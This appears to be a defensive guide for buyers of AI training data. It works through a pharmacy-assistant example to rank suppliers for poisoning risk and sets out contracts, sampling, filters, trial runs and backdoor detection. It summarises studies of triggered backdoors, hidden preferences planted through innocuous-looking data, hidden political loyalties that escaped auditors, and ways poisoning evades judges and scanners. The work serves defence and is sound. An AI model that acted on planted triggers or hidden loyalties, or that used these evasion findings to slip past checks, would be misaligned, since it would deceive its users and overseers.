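Suppose a company is training an assistant for pharmacists. The assistant answers questions about medicines, reorders stock and sends messages to patients. The company has 1,000 hours of reviewing time and has bought five datasets from five suppliers:

- a licensed news archive of a million articles, or about a billion tokens, for mid-training
- 20,000 expert answers about medicines from 160 pharmacists, for supervised fine-tuning
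- 5,000 safety conversations from 25 writers, for the same stage
- 50,000 ratings of ordinary answers from 250 raters, for direct preference optimisation
- 200 reinforcement learning environments from five engineers, for the final stage

The hours in the table assume five minutes for each article, answer or conversation, three minutes for each rating, and two and a half hours for each environment.

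| Purchase | Insertion | Survival | Missed by tests | Severity | Risk score | Hours to check everything | Score per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conversations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 54 | 417 | 12.9 |
| Environments | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 36 | 500 | 7.2 |
| Expert answers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 54 | 1,667 | 3.2 |
| Ratings | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 36 | 2,500 | 1.4 |
| News archive | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 83,333 | 0.03 |

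Each pharmacist wrote 125 answers on average and each safety writer 200 conversations, so one dishonest contributor to either set could plant a simple trigger. A single rater supplied only 0.4% of the ratings, well below the shares that worked in experiments, but someone at the supplier could alter far more of them. Nobody knows how many faulty graders it takes to change a model, so the environments' score of 2 is a guess. They also score 2 for tests because a model that cheats leaves evidence that people can find by reading its attempts.

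The company can check all the safety conversations and environments in 917 hours. The remaining 83 hours would cover about 1,000 of the 20,000 expert answers. If 100 of those 20,000 were bad and a reviewer had a 5% chance of recognising a bad one when reading it, checking 1,000 at random would give only a 22% chance of catching even one. The company would probably do better to spend those hours on answers about the medicines for which a mistake is most dangerous.

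These scores are rough, and multiplying them assumes that a 2 means twice the risk of a 1. A buyer can sensibly treat purchases within a factor of two of each other as tied, such as the safety conversations and the environments here.

A worse flaw of dividing by hours is that the archive comes last however dangerous it is, because reading it takes so long. Even with the highest marks on all four questions, it would score only 0.1 per 100 hours, while the safety conversations would score 0.24 with the lowest marks. For a set as large as the archive, the buyer should enter the hours for an automatic search and consider separately how much such a search could find. The buyer should also consider how much a review of ratings could find, since a reviewer can spend three minutes on a reversed choice and see nothing wrong with it.

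### What heavy clean training would change

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When they poisoned 2% of the refusals (90 examples), a trigger made the models give harmful answers more than 90% of the time. They then trained the models on clean ratings of which answer was less harmful, and the trigger's success rate fell to nearly zero.

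If the pharmacy company writes a large set of such ratings itself and uses them straight after fine-tuning, the survival score for the safety conversations drops from 2 to 1. This halves their risk score to 27, or 6.5 points per 100 hours of checking, just behind the environments. The expert answers keep their 54 points because ratings of harmful requests don't correct wrong doses. The expert answers now have the highest risk score, but they still rank third per hour of checking.

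Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find without removing it. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia to switch to German after a trigger, the model sometimes switched after similar phrases too. Further clean training quickly stopped it from switching after the similar phrases, but its response to the real trigger faded slowly. A tester trying phrases close to the trigger would therefore have been more likely to notice the backdoor before the clean training than after.

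The benefit also depends on the later ratings being clean. With 0.5% of the refusals poisoned, or about 22 examples, clean preference training left no working backdoor. When Sanderson and colleagues also reversed 1% of the ratings, the trigger worked every time in their smallest model. Reversing 1.5% of the ratings without poisoning any refusals made it work 92.8% of the time.

The two percentages that Sanderson and colleagues describe as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% refer to datasets of very different sizes. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in that public collection, 1.5% is about 640 reversed ratings, while the combined attack used about 425 reversed ratings and 22 refusals. The combined attack worked better with about 30% fewer items.

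With a separate reward model, neither kind of poisoning worked alone, but in the larger models they worked when combined. A clean round of direct preference optimisation between the two stopped the combination from working.

The danger arises when both datasets contain the same trigger. When the researchers gave each dataset its own trigger and used both in one request, the result closely matched that of the later trigger alone. Two saboteurs acting independently are therefore less worrying than one supplier that contributes to both stages. If the pharmacy company bought its ratings of harmful requests from the supplier of its safety conversations, it should raise the survival score for the conversations to 3. The conversations would then score 81 points, or 19.4 per 100 hours, and clearly rank first.

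### When price and token count mislead

The news archive would come first by a wide margin if the buyer ranked purchases by token count. The expert answers contain about 10 million tokens, at 500 tokens per answer, and the environments supply no answer text. But 200 environments would generate about 180 million tokens of training text if the number and length of attempts matched those calculated earlier for other models. Token counts are also a poor guide to backdoors, though they help with ordinary mistakes if the buyer compares texts on the same subject in the same training stage.

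Price mostly reflects how long an item takes to produce. Cheaper items can be riskier, because a saboteur can write short ones much faster than expert tasks. Price can also include things unrelated to risk, such as an exclusive licence. It does give some indication of severity, since buyers tend to pay specialists for subjects where mistakes are serious. But a buyer who starts with the most expensive purchase could easily leave the cheap safety conversations until last.

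### Starting with web text instead

Three of the five purchases in the example are fine-tuning or preference training data from suppliers with many outside workers. A sceptic could object that these workers at least have contracts, while anyone can publish a web page.

Hu and colleagues take this view in their study of pretraining backdoors, describing post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe" and web text as the opening for attackers. Their most effective poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose, so a filter that looks for chat transcripts would not remove them. The better of their two triggers was a kind of file path that a victim's own computer might supply, so the attacker would not have to send the model anything. The attack also grew stronger with model size, with a success rate of 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.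 The poisoned models scored almost the same as clean models on general tests.

Older work points in the same direction. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried four kinds of attack with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, and three still had measurable effects after post-training. The simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish, lasted through post-training with 0.001% poisoned. An attacker might be able to poison this much data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, equal to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining collection. They also found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to cause gibberish at every model size they tried.

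This is a strong reason to worry about web text, but having reviewers read it would achieve almost nothing. At five minutes a page, the pharmacy company's 1,000 hours would cover 12,000 of the billions of pages in a pretraining set. Engineers can instead reduce the risk by filtering the text and controlling how they collect it.

Hu and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that post-training data is safe. The reports of rented accounts and unchecked qualifications give reason to doubt that. Still, the open web might well be the easiest way in for an outside attacker. A licensed archive is harder to enter, so this argument only partly applies to it.

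### Starting with the model that wrote the data

Other models write much of the text in current fine-tuning mixtures. One person who edits the generating model's instructions can affect every example, which no contractor could do by hand. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a biased model can pass on its bias through harmless-looking stories and code, even though people see generated data as "cleaner" than raw web text.

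The most worrying evidence comes from Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*. They secretly instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it give short answers to the 52,000 Alpaca requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable enthusiasm for it. The remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion or a one-line definition, looked like training data for concise answers. The researchers fine-tuned other models on this data and asked them to name their favourite things.

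After training on the poisoned dataset with a random tenth of the examples removed as a control, GPT-4.1 named the target in 33% to 80% of its answers, depending on the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did. A judge model that was told exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. When another model paraphrased every answer before training, GPT-4.1 still named the target 44% to 60% of the time for three of the four targets, but only 8% for Stalin. None of the 11 defences the researchers tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. Reading the whole dataset would probably waste a buyer's time, although the researchers did not formally test human reviewers.

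The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Every example was poisoned in the main tests, so a generated purchase that makes up 1% of a mixture would probably have much less effect, unless the developer used it alone in a short final stage. The type of request also mattered. With 5,000 very open-ended requests, the trained model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for requests that allowed fewer answers. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* also found the effect clearest in flexible kinds of writing. Questions about the correct dose of a medicine leave less room for it.

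By this argument, if a supplier used a model, the pharmacy company should ask which one and read its instructions before reading any answers. That might take an hour and cover the whole delivery. It won't catch a supplier that hands over false instructions, or contractors who secretly use chatbots, because they leave no instructions to read. A buyer that generates the data itself avoids both problems but must watch its own staff and the generating model.

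### Testing the finished model instead

A test of the finished model covers every source at once, including web text, purchased answers and instructions that nobody kept. It is also the only option for many organisations, because they cannot see the training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that the US government's TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often acquire them this way. The programme also found that models can develop exploitable weaknesses by learning false shortcuts from data that nobody tampered with, which a reviewer looking for bad items would have no reason to reject. Draganov and colleagues want developers to supplement data checks with tests of the finished model and inspection of its internal workings.

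Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations. Auditors questioned the models in five ways, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or starting an answer for the model to complete. The auditors found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user would activate the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, their best method succeeded 17% of the time on one model and less often on the others.

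Checking the training data worked better. A language model rated 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. With about 3% poisoned, 1 of the 3 highest-rated conversations was. Lamerton and Roger call this kind of monitoring "a primary line of defence", which is probably the closest any of these researchers come to recommending data checks first. But these counts are very small, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged terrible acts. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that the check could miss subtler data.

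*Phantom Transfer* describes an example of such data, with nearly the opposite results. The data checks failed, but when the team directly questioned a model with the standard form of the attack, a judge found something odd in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. A buyer who used only one kind of check would therefore miss attacks that the other can catch.

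Tests of finished models are improving. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger, by briefly retraining a small part of the model. The method worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have yet to compare it with others. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models and recommend combining several safeguards.

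A late test also finds problems only after the buyer has paid for training, and it may not show which of five suppliers was responsible. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean, so the buyer may have to discard the suspect data and train again.

*AuditBench* (2026) gave an automated investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. Models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations were harder to expose than models that had learned it from machine-written documents. If the same is true of purchased data, a test after training is more likely to miss a behaviour planted in fine-tuning examples than one planted in documents. That is a good reason to read the examples before training.

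## Contract terms, delivery checks and trial training runs

Preparing to review a dataset starts with the contract, because several useful checks depend on information that the supplier may not keep unless the buyer asks for it in advance. For example, if 20,000 answers arrive with no record of who wrote them, the buyer can't compare contributors or remove one person's work.

### Terms to agree before buying

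The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper wrote *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* for companies buying AI systems, but most of its advice also suits datasets. It recommends a right to audit or request documents, a deadline for reporting incidents, a warranty of data integrity, and a clause on who is liable for harm. It also tells buyers to check how a vendor oversees its subcontractors. The table applies this advice to the weaknesses found at data suppliers.

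| Subject | A weak term | A stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontracting | The supplier answers for its subcontractors | The supplier also names each one and binds it to the same terms |
| Worker identity | The supplier checks identity when an account opens | The supplier repeats the check during the work and gives each person a single code across all accounts |
| AI use | The supplier forbids it | The supplier also reports any model it used, with the model's instructions |
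| Incidents | The supplier reports stolen personal data | The supplier reports any intrusion within 72 hours and states whether the intruder could have changed items or guidelines |
| Audit | The buyer may ask for documents | The buyer may also inspect edit histories and interview contributors |

The stronger incident term would have helped Mercor's customers, because the company's public statements did not address whether the intruder had altered any data. The 72-hour deadline is only an example, and a buyer that trains on new deliveries every day may need a shorter one.

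Liability is probably the hardest term to negotiate. Penningtons Manches Cooper warns that repairing the damage from poisoned data often means retraining the model. Retraining could cost far more than the dataset did, so a refund might cover little of the loss.

A buyer could also employ the writers directly. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) reports that a Polish instruction-data project hired more than 50 annotators on employment contracts, trained them for four weeks and held weekly meetings. Employment makes it easier to know who is doing the work, though an employee can still be dishonest.

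### A record for each item

The supplier should deliver a record with every item, containing:

- the codes of the person who wrote it and of each reviewer
- the version of the guidelines they followed
- every edit, with the editor's code, the time and the earlier text
- any AI model that wrote or changed the text
- a cryptographic hash of each version.

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one letter produces a different string. If the supplier sends the hash when a reviewer approves an item, the buyer can recalculate it on delivery and again before training to check that the item hasn't changed. C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for tracing digital content, describes this check for whole datasets in *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. With a separate hash for each item, the buyer can see which items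 changed, not just that the file did.

Hashes don't help against a dishonest contractor, because a poisoned answer gets a valid hash like any other. They also fail if an intruder can replace both the item and its hash, so the buyer should keep its own copy of the hashes.

### Official guidance and binding rules

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends recording data changes in a signed log that nobody can edit afterwards, and that whoever revises a dataset, including fine-tuning or human-feedback data, sign the revision. It advises buyers to strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. It also advises developers to verify the database's certificate before each training run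 and abort the run if the check fails.

These measures fit the item records above, but much of the document's supply-chain section is about web-scale datasets. A promise of "no known compromised data" is also limited, because a supplier could honestly make it without ever checking the data.

If there are only a few poisoned samples, the NSA suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. This conflicts with later evidence from Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data did little against 50 or more examples with a trigger. Extra clean data is more likely to help with untriggered mistakes, if it covers the same subject.

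None of this is compulsory. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA only "encouraged" organisations to review the advice. The standards institute NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The draft extends supplier checks to the origin and integrity of data, according to the National Law Review. In a roadmap in May, NIST (2026) listed an initial public draft and a final version as further steps, so a contract that refers to the profile should specify the version. The profile is voluntary too, though KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

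The EU's AI Act is binding, but its relevant requirements cover only systems classed as high-risk. *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the security company SOCRadar notes that it lists data poisoning as a threat. *Article 10 Data and data governance* covers the origin of data and preparation work such as annotation. Article 25(4), which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and third parties that supply its tools, services, components or processes. A company that sells annotation work seems to fit that description, although the article does not mention datasets by name.

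The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. *Article 15* will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Until then, a buyer gets most of its protection from its own contracts.

### How much of a delivery to read

Suppose a delivery has *N* items and a reviewer reads *s* of them at random. Each item has a chance of *s*/*N* of being in the sample. If *k* items are bad, the chance of drawing at least one of them is about

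1 − (1 − *s*/*N*)^*k*

If a delivery contains 50 bad items, a sample of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one when the delivery has 10,000 items, and a 22% chance when it has 100,000. The reviewer also has to recognise the bad item. If the reviewer notices only one in five, *s*/*N* becomes 0.2 × *s*/*N*, and the chances of catching at least one fall to about 40% and 5%.

The next table shows how many items a reviewer must read for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 50. The hours are based on five minutes per item.

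| Items in the delivery | If the reviewer recognises every bad item | If the reviewer recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 580 items, 48 hours | 2,900 items, 242 hours |
| 100,000 | 5,800 items, 485 hours | 29,100 items, 2,420 hours |

Reviewers who are better at recognizing problems in the data save as much reading as a smaller delivery would. One who knows the subject and has seen the supplier's guidelines could be as useful as several reviewers without that knowledge.

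Even if a perfect reviewer reads 500 random items and finds nothing wrong, up to about 0.6% of the delivery could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. That is 60 items in a delivery of 10,000 and 600 in one of 100,000, while the simplest triggers needed only 50 to 100 bad items.

Many annotation projects decide whether to accept a batch by its error rate. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which used human judgements of videos, inspected a random 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to another annotator if more than 10% of the inspected judgements were wrong. This works well for careless mistakes, but a batch of 1,000 with 50 poisoned items would probably pass, even if the inspector recognised every bad item in the sample. Buyers need a separate rule for suspected tampering, under which a single confirmed poisoned item stops the delivery.

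### Comparing contributors

Paid annotators can be careless even when they have high approval rates. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinions on Reddit, used workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. Agreement between them was still lower than expected in the first two batches, and the study found that several prolific workers were labelling posts without reading them. Their approval rates were high partly because customers fear bad reviews if they reject work.

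The team then compared each worker's labels with the majority choice of the seven other people who had labelled the same post. It removed the labels of anyone who agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time, then had those posts relabelled.

Hidden attention checks, which tell the worker to pick a particular answer, can also catch people who aren't reading. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes a test in which one annotator failed these checks. Another passed them but agreed so little with the others on one question that the researchers excluded this person too. A buyer should therefore use attention checks and also measure agreement between annotators.

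Neither would easily find a saboteur. Suppose a rater who normally agrees with the majority on 75% of 2,000 pairs reverses their choice on 50 pairs that contain a trigger. The overall agreement rate falls only to about 74%. The rate within those 50 pairs would be 25%, but the buyer would need some idea of what they have in common to group them.

Agreement scores also don't suit expert answers, because two good emails or explanations can be completely different. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* deliberately did not calculate them and had senior annotators with doctorates review the work instead. Preference data has a similar problem, because there is often no correct choice to compare a rating with (*Users as Annotators*, 2025).

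Reading one person's written answers together probably helps, because it can make a bad item easier to recognise. A strange order code that looks harmless in one refund conversation may look suspicious when it appears in a fourth by the same writer. Grouping answers this way doesn't make a random sample more likely to contain a bad item if everyone contributed equally.

### Searching for duplicates and patterns

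Software can search a whole delivery for phrases that come mostly from one contributor. If 100 contributors each write 100 items and a phrase appears in 50 items, an even spread would average half an item per contributor. The phrase would stand out if all 50 came from the same one. Some results will be innocent, because people have favourite expressions and may specialise in certain subjects.

The buyer should search requests and answers together across all deliveries from the same supplier. A phrase in the request that always comes with an unusual kind of answer deserves more attention than one that is merely common. Someone who spreads 50 items over ten rented accounts would be harder to find, which is another reason to ask for one code per person.

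The NSA recommends looking for near-duplicates as well as exact copies. These searches can reveal recycled work and show how often the model would train on one badly worded problem. They are less useful for finding triggers based on a theme or writing style, because the items that contain such a trigger may not share any words.

### Automatic filters and what they miss

How well automatic filters work depends heavily on how openly bad the data is. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard, an open safety classifier, on an equal mixture of good and harmful advice and reported an AUC of 0.9998. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

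Filters missed more than 90% of the bad items that were harder to recognise, such as the directly altered recordings in *Malice in Agentland* and the concise answers in *Phantom Transfer*.

False alarms can also use up the time a filter is supposed to save. Suppose a delivery of 100,000 items contains 50 bad ones, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the good items. At five minutes each, reviewers would spend about 83 hours reading roughly 1,000 good items to find the bad ones it had also flagged. That is still far less time than reading everything, so a filter with a low false-alarm rate can be worthwhile even if it misses many bad items, as long as the buyer doesn't treat unflagged items as safe.

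### Training with and without one supplier's data

A trial run measures the effect of a supplier's data directly. The developer trains one copy of a model on the planned mixture and another on the same mixture without the supplier's items, then gives both copies the same tests. If the purchase is large, the developer should replace the supplier's items in the second mixture with an equal amount of trusted data on similar subjects, so that both copies train on the same amount of data.

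One pair of runs isn't enough, because whether a backdoor works can depend on chance, as it did in *SilentCall*. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtered dataset, using four random starting points and three data orders.

The cost of trial runs is easy to estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a graphics processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 33 hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. Twelve runs with a supplier's data and 12 without it would take 800 processor-hours. Checking five suppliers separately would take 2,400 processor-hours rather than 4,000, because all five comparisons can share the 12 runs that include all the data. This would cost $7,200 at an assumed $3 an hour. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the five checks would take 30,000 processor-hours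 and cost $90,000.

Training only on the purchased items or using a smaller model makes a trial run cheaper but less reliable. Some backdoors develop only when the developer adds similar clean data, and different models can react very differently to the same examples.

The tests also need enough questions on each subject. If a supplier's data raises the rate of bad answers on a subject from 2% to 5%, the buyer needs to ask each model about 590 questions on that subject to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. General tests rarely include that many questions on one medicine or one type of refund.

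Even a test of a million ordinary questions can miss an unknown trigger. The developer can partly address this by using the supplier's own requests as test questions, since a trigger planted in the requests should appear in some of them. If 50 of 10,000 requests contain a trigger and the developer keeps a random 1,000 out of training, about five of those will contain it. Someone would still have to notice five odd answers among 1,000, and the remaining 45 poisoned items might be too few to plant the backdoor. None of the experiments described so far tested this method.

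### Tracing bad behaviour to particular examples

When a trial model misbehaves, the buyer will want to know which examples caused it. Training data attribution estimates which ones did, without retraining the model for every example. Paulo and colleagues tested it on emergent misalignment, using wrong advice about cars, careers and education.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples from one subject at a time. They then collected ten answers from it to each of 44 questions and had another model rate how well the answers fitted human values. From these answers, they calculated the change in the model's parameters that would make harmful answers more likely, and compared the direction of that change with the gradient of each training example. An example gets a high score if training on it pushes the model towards the harmful answers.

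In the standard formula, the influence of example *m* is

−∇*φ* · *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*ₘ

where ∇*φ* is the gradient of the behaviour, ∇*ℓ*ₘ is the gradient of the loss on the example, and *H* describes how the total loss curves as the parameters change. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. Calculating *H* exactly would be far too expensive for a large language model, so the researchers used an approximation. They also tried leaving *H* out and measuring only the angle between the two gradients, which was faster and worked almost as well.

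To check the scores, they removed a fifth of the career examples and trained again.

| Examples removed | Rate of misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

The attribution scores therefore captured real differences between examples that all looked harmful. But removing the 1,180 most influential examples lowered the rate by only about five percentage points. A buyer who deleted only the highest-scoring examples would still have a badly misaligned model.

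Training on only a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, caused at least as much misalignment as training on the full set. Training on only the 59 most influential examples, repeated to keep the number of updates the same, caused most of that misalignment, while the 59 least influential had hardly any effect. These results don't show how many bad examples a large, otherwise clean dataset could contain before the model became misaligned.

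WildGuard was better than attribution at finding bad advice. In the equal mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for attribution. The paper is unclear about which method then changed the model's behaviour more, as it describes the two as equally effective in one sentence and attribution as better in another.

Scores from a small trial model may not carry over to the final one. Two training runs of the same model gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. The buyer would need to calculate the scores on the model it plans to use.

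Attribution also requires an example of the bad behaviour to trace, which a buyer won't have if nobody has found the trigger. This makes the method more useful for deciding what to read after a failed test than for approving a delivery. Its scores don't show why an example matters, either. Paulo and colleagues found that overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but the correlations were only moderate.

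### Looking for planted content in the trained model

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, developed a way to find content tied to a type of task, like the planted words in PoisonForge's poems, by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. They tested it on this kind of poisoning, adding 10, 30 or 50 altered examples to 1,000 sound ones.

The search has two stages. In the first, the original model generates up to 64 tokens for each of 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks, and software compares the probabilities that both models assign to each possible next token. The three tasks with the largest average difference go to the second stage, where both models generate 90 answers per task. The software raises an alarm if any string of up to six words appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original model's.

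| Test | Correct task identified |
|---|---|
| All poisoned Llama models | 56 of 108 |
| Llama models with the planted content in at least 60% of answers | 45 of 53 |
| All poisoned Qwen models | 61 of 108 |
| Llama models, with reworded instructions | 34 of 108 |
| Llama models, with the poisoned task missing from the list | 0 of 108 |
| Llama models trained on 40 or 100 ordinary tasks instead of 20 | At most 2 of 12 |
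| The same models, with ten tasks going to the second stage | 8 of 12 |

The search found most of the strong attacks and wrongly flagged only 1 of 30 clean models. Fine-tuning had led that model to use the harmless phrase "make sure" often in its summaries. Most of the attacked models it missed produced the planted content in fewer than 60% of their answers, which could still do damage. The method also depends on repeated wording, so an attacker got past the second stage by using five different names for the same target.

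The drop from 8 correct results to at most 2 is a serious problem for buyers, because real mixtures cover many tasks and ordinary training on them also changes the model. Sending ten tasks to the second stage solved the problem in this test, but took 3.3 times as much computing for that stage and led to more false alarms in a separate test. The extra computing is still small compared with a training run, at about 2.3 processor-minutes per task for the fine-tuned model's answers.

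Unlike the outside auditor in the study, a developer knows which tasks are in its training data, so it can put them all on the list. It can also train clean comparison models. When Sun and colleagues compared the internal activity of poisoned models with that of clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks, the poisoned task was in the top three every time. But the second stage recognised the planted content in only 64 of the 108 models, even when the researchers gave it the right task.

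### Looking for triggers in the trained model

Sun and colleagues tried an existing scanner that looks for a trigger in the text a model produces. It identified two of the four models with fixed triggers, but none of the 18 models they tested with task-based poisoning. A buyer who wants to cover both types needs to search for triggers and separately for task-based poisoning.

The US TrojAI programme settled on two main ways to find triggers. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues report that it works best on smaller models and when the tester has a reference set of other models. Trigger inversion uses the model's behaviour to reconstruct an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but it takes much more computing.

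In one round with large language models, four teams' detectors reached a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the models they were built for. Every trigger in that round's poisoned models had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers had made much less difference, lowering the median AUC by less than 0.05.

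Even a weak trigger can do damage if the model receives it often. The evaluators found that detectors easily became too specialised in the models used to develop them and were sensitive to details such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from different teams improved the results on the test models, though the gains on separate models varied.

The programme did little testing of models above 7 billion parameters and did not cover advanced reasoning models or agents. Its perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on the models that most large developers train now. A buyer can reasonably use these detectors as an extra check, especially on a small trial model, but should not approve a supplier only because a scan found nothing.

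### What to do after finding a problem

The buyer should first stop any training run that uses the delivery and isolate every copy. Keeping one sealed copy outside the training system would be better than following the NSA's advice not to store suspicious data at all. Investigators will need the copy to trace the problem, and the buyer may need it as evidence against the supplier.

One confirmed bad item can mean there are many more. If a reviewer reads 5% of the delivery and recognises one in five of the bad items they read, they have a 1% chance of catching any particular bad item. Finding one then suggests that the delivery contains about 100, though an estimate from a single case is very uncertain.

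Investigators can use the item records to find other items that may have the same fault. They should pull everything by the same writer, including work in other deliveries, and then everything the same reviewer approved. If the fault came from the guidelines, they need all the items written under the same version. If a model wrote the answer, they need everything it produced under the same instructions. They should also look for copies in other datasets, since developers reuse purchased problems and successful attempts. When the writer's identity is uncertain, removing all the work from the account is safer than keeping the items that look fine.

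If a model has already trained on the data, the most dependable repair is to return to a version saved before the affected stage and retrain without the suspect items. Corrective training is cheaper but may leave part of a backdoor in place. It is better suited to the broad effects of bad advice in the data.

If the old model has to stay in use for a while, the buyer can monitor its inputs for the trigger. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues report that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could usually detect when a backdoor was active, with a median AUC of 0.993 at the best layer. The evaluators trained the classifier on inputs with the known trigger, so this method can't replace the search for an unknown trigger.

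The buyer then needs to run the repaired model through the original tests, the test that exposed the problem and new questions that nobody used during the repair. If 300 varied prompts with the trigger produce no bad answers, the true rate for such prompts is probably below 1%. This holds only if the buyer has found the exact trigger, because clean training can remove the response to similar phrases before it removes the response to the trigger itself, as it did in Pythia.
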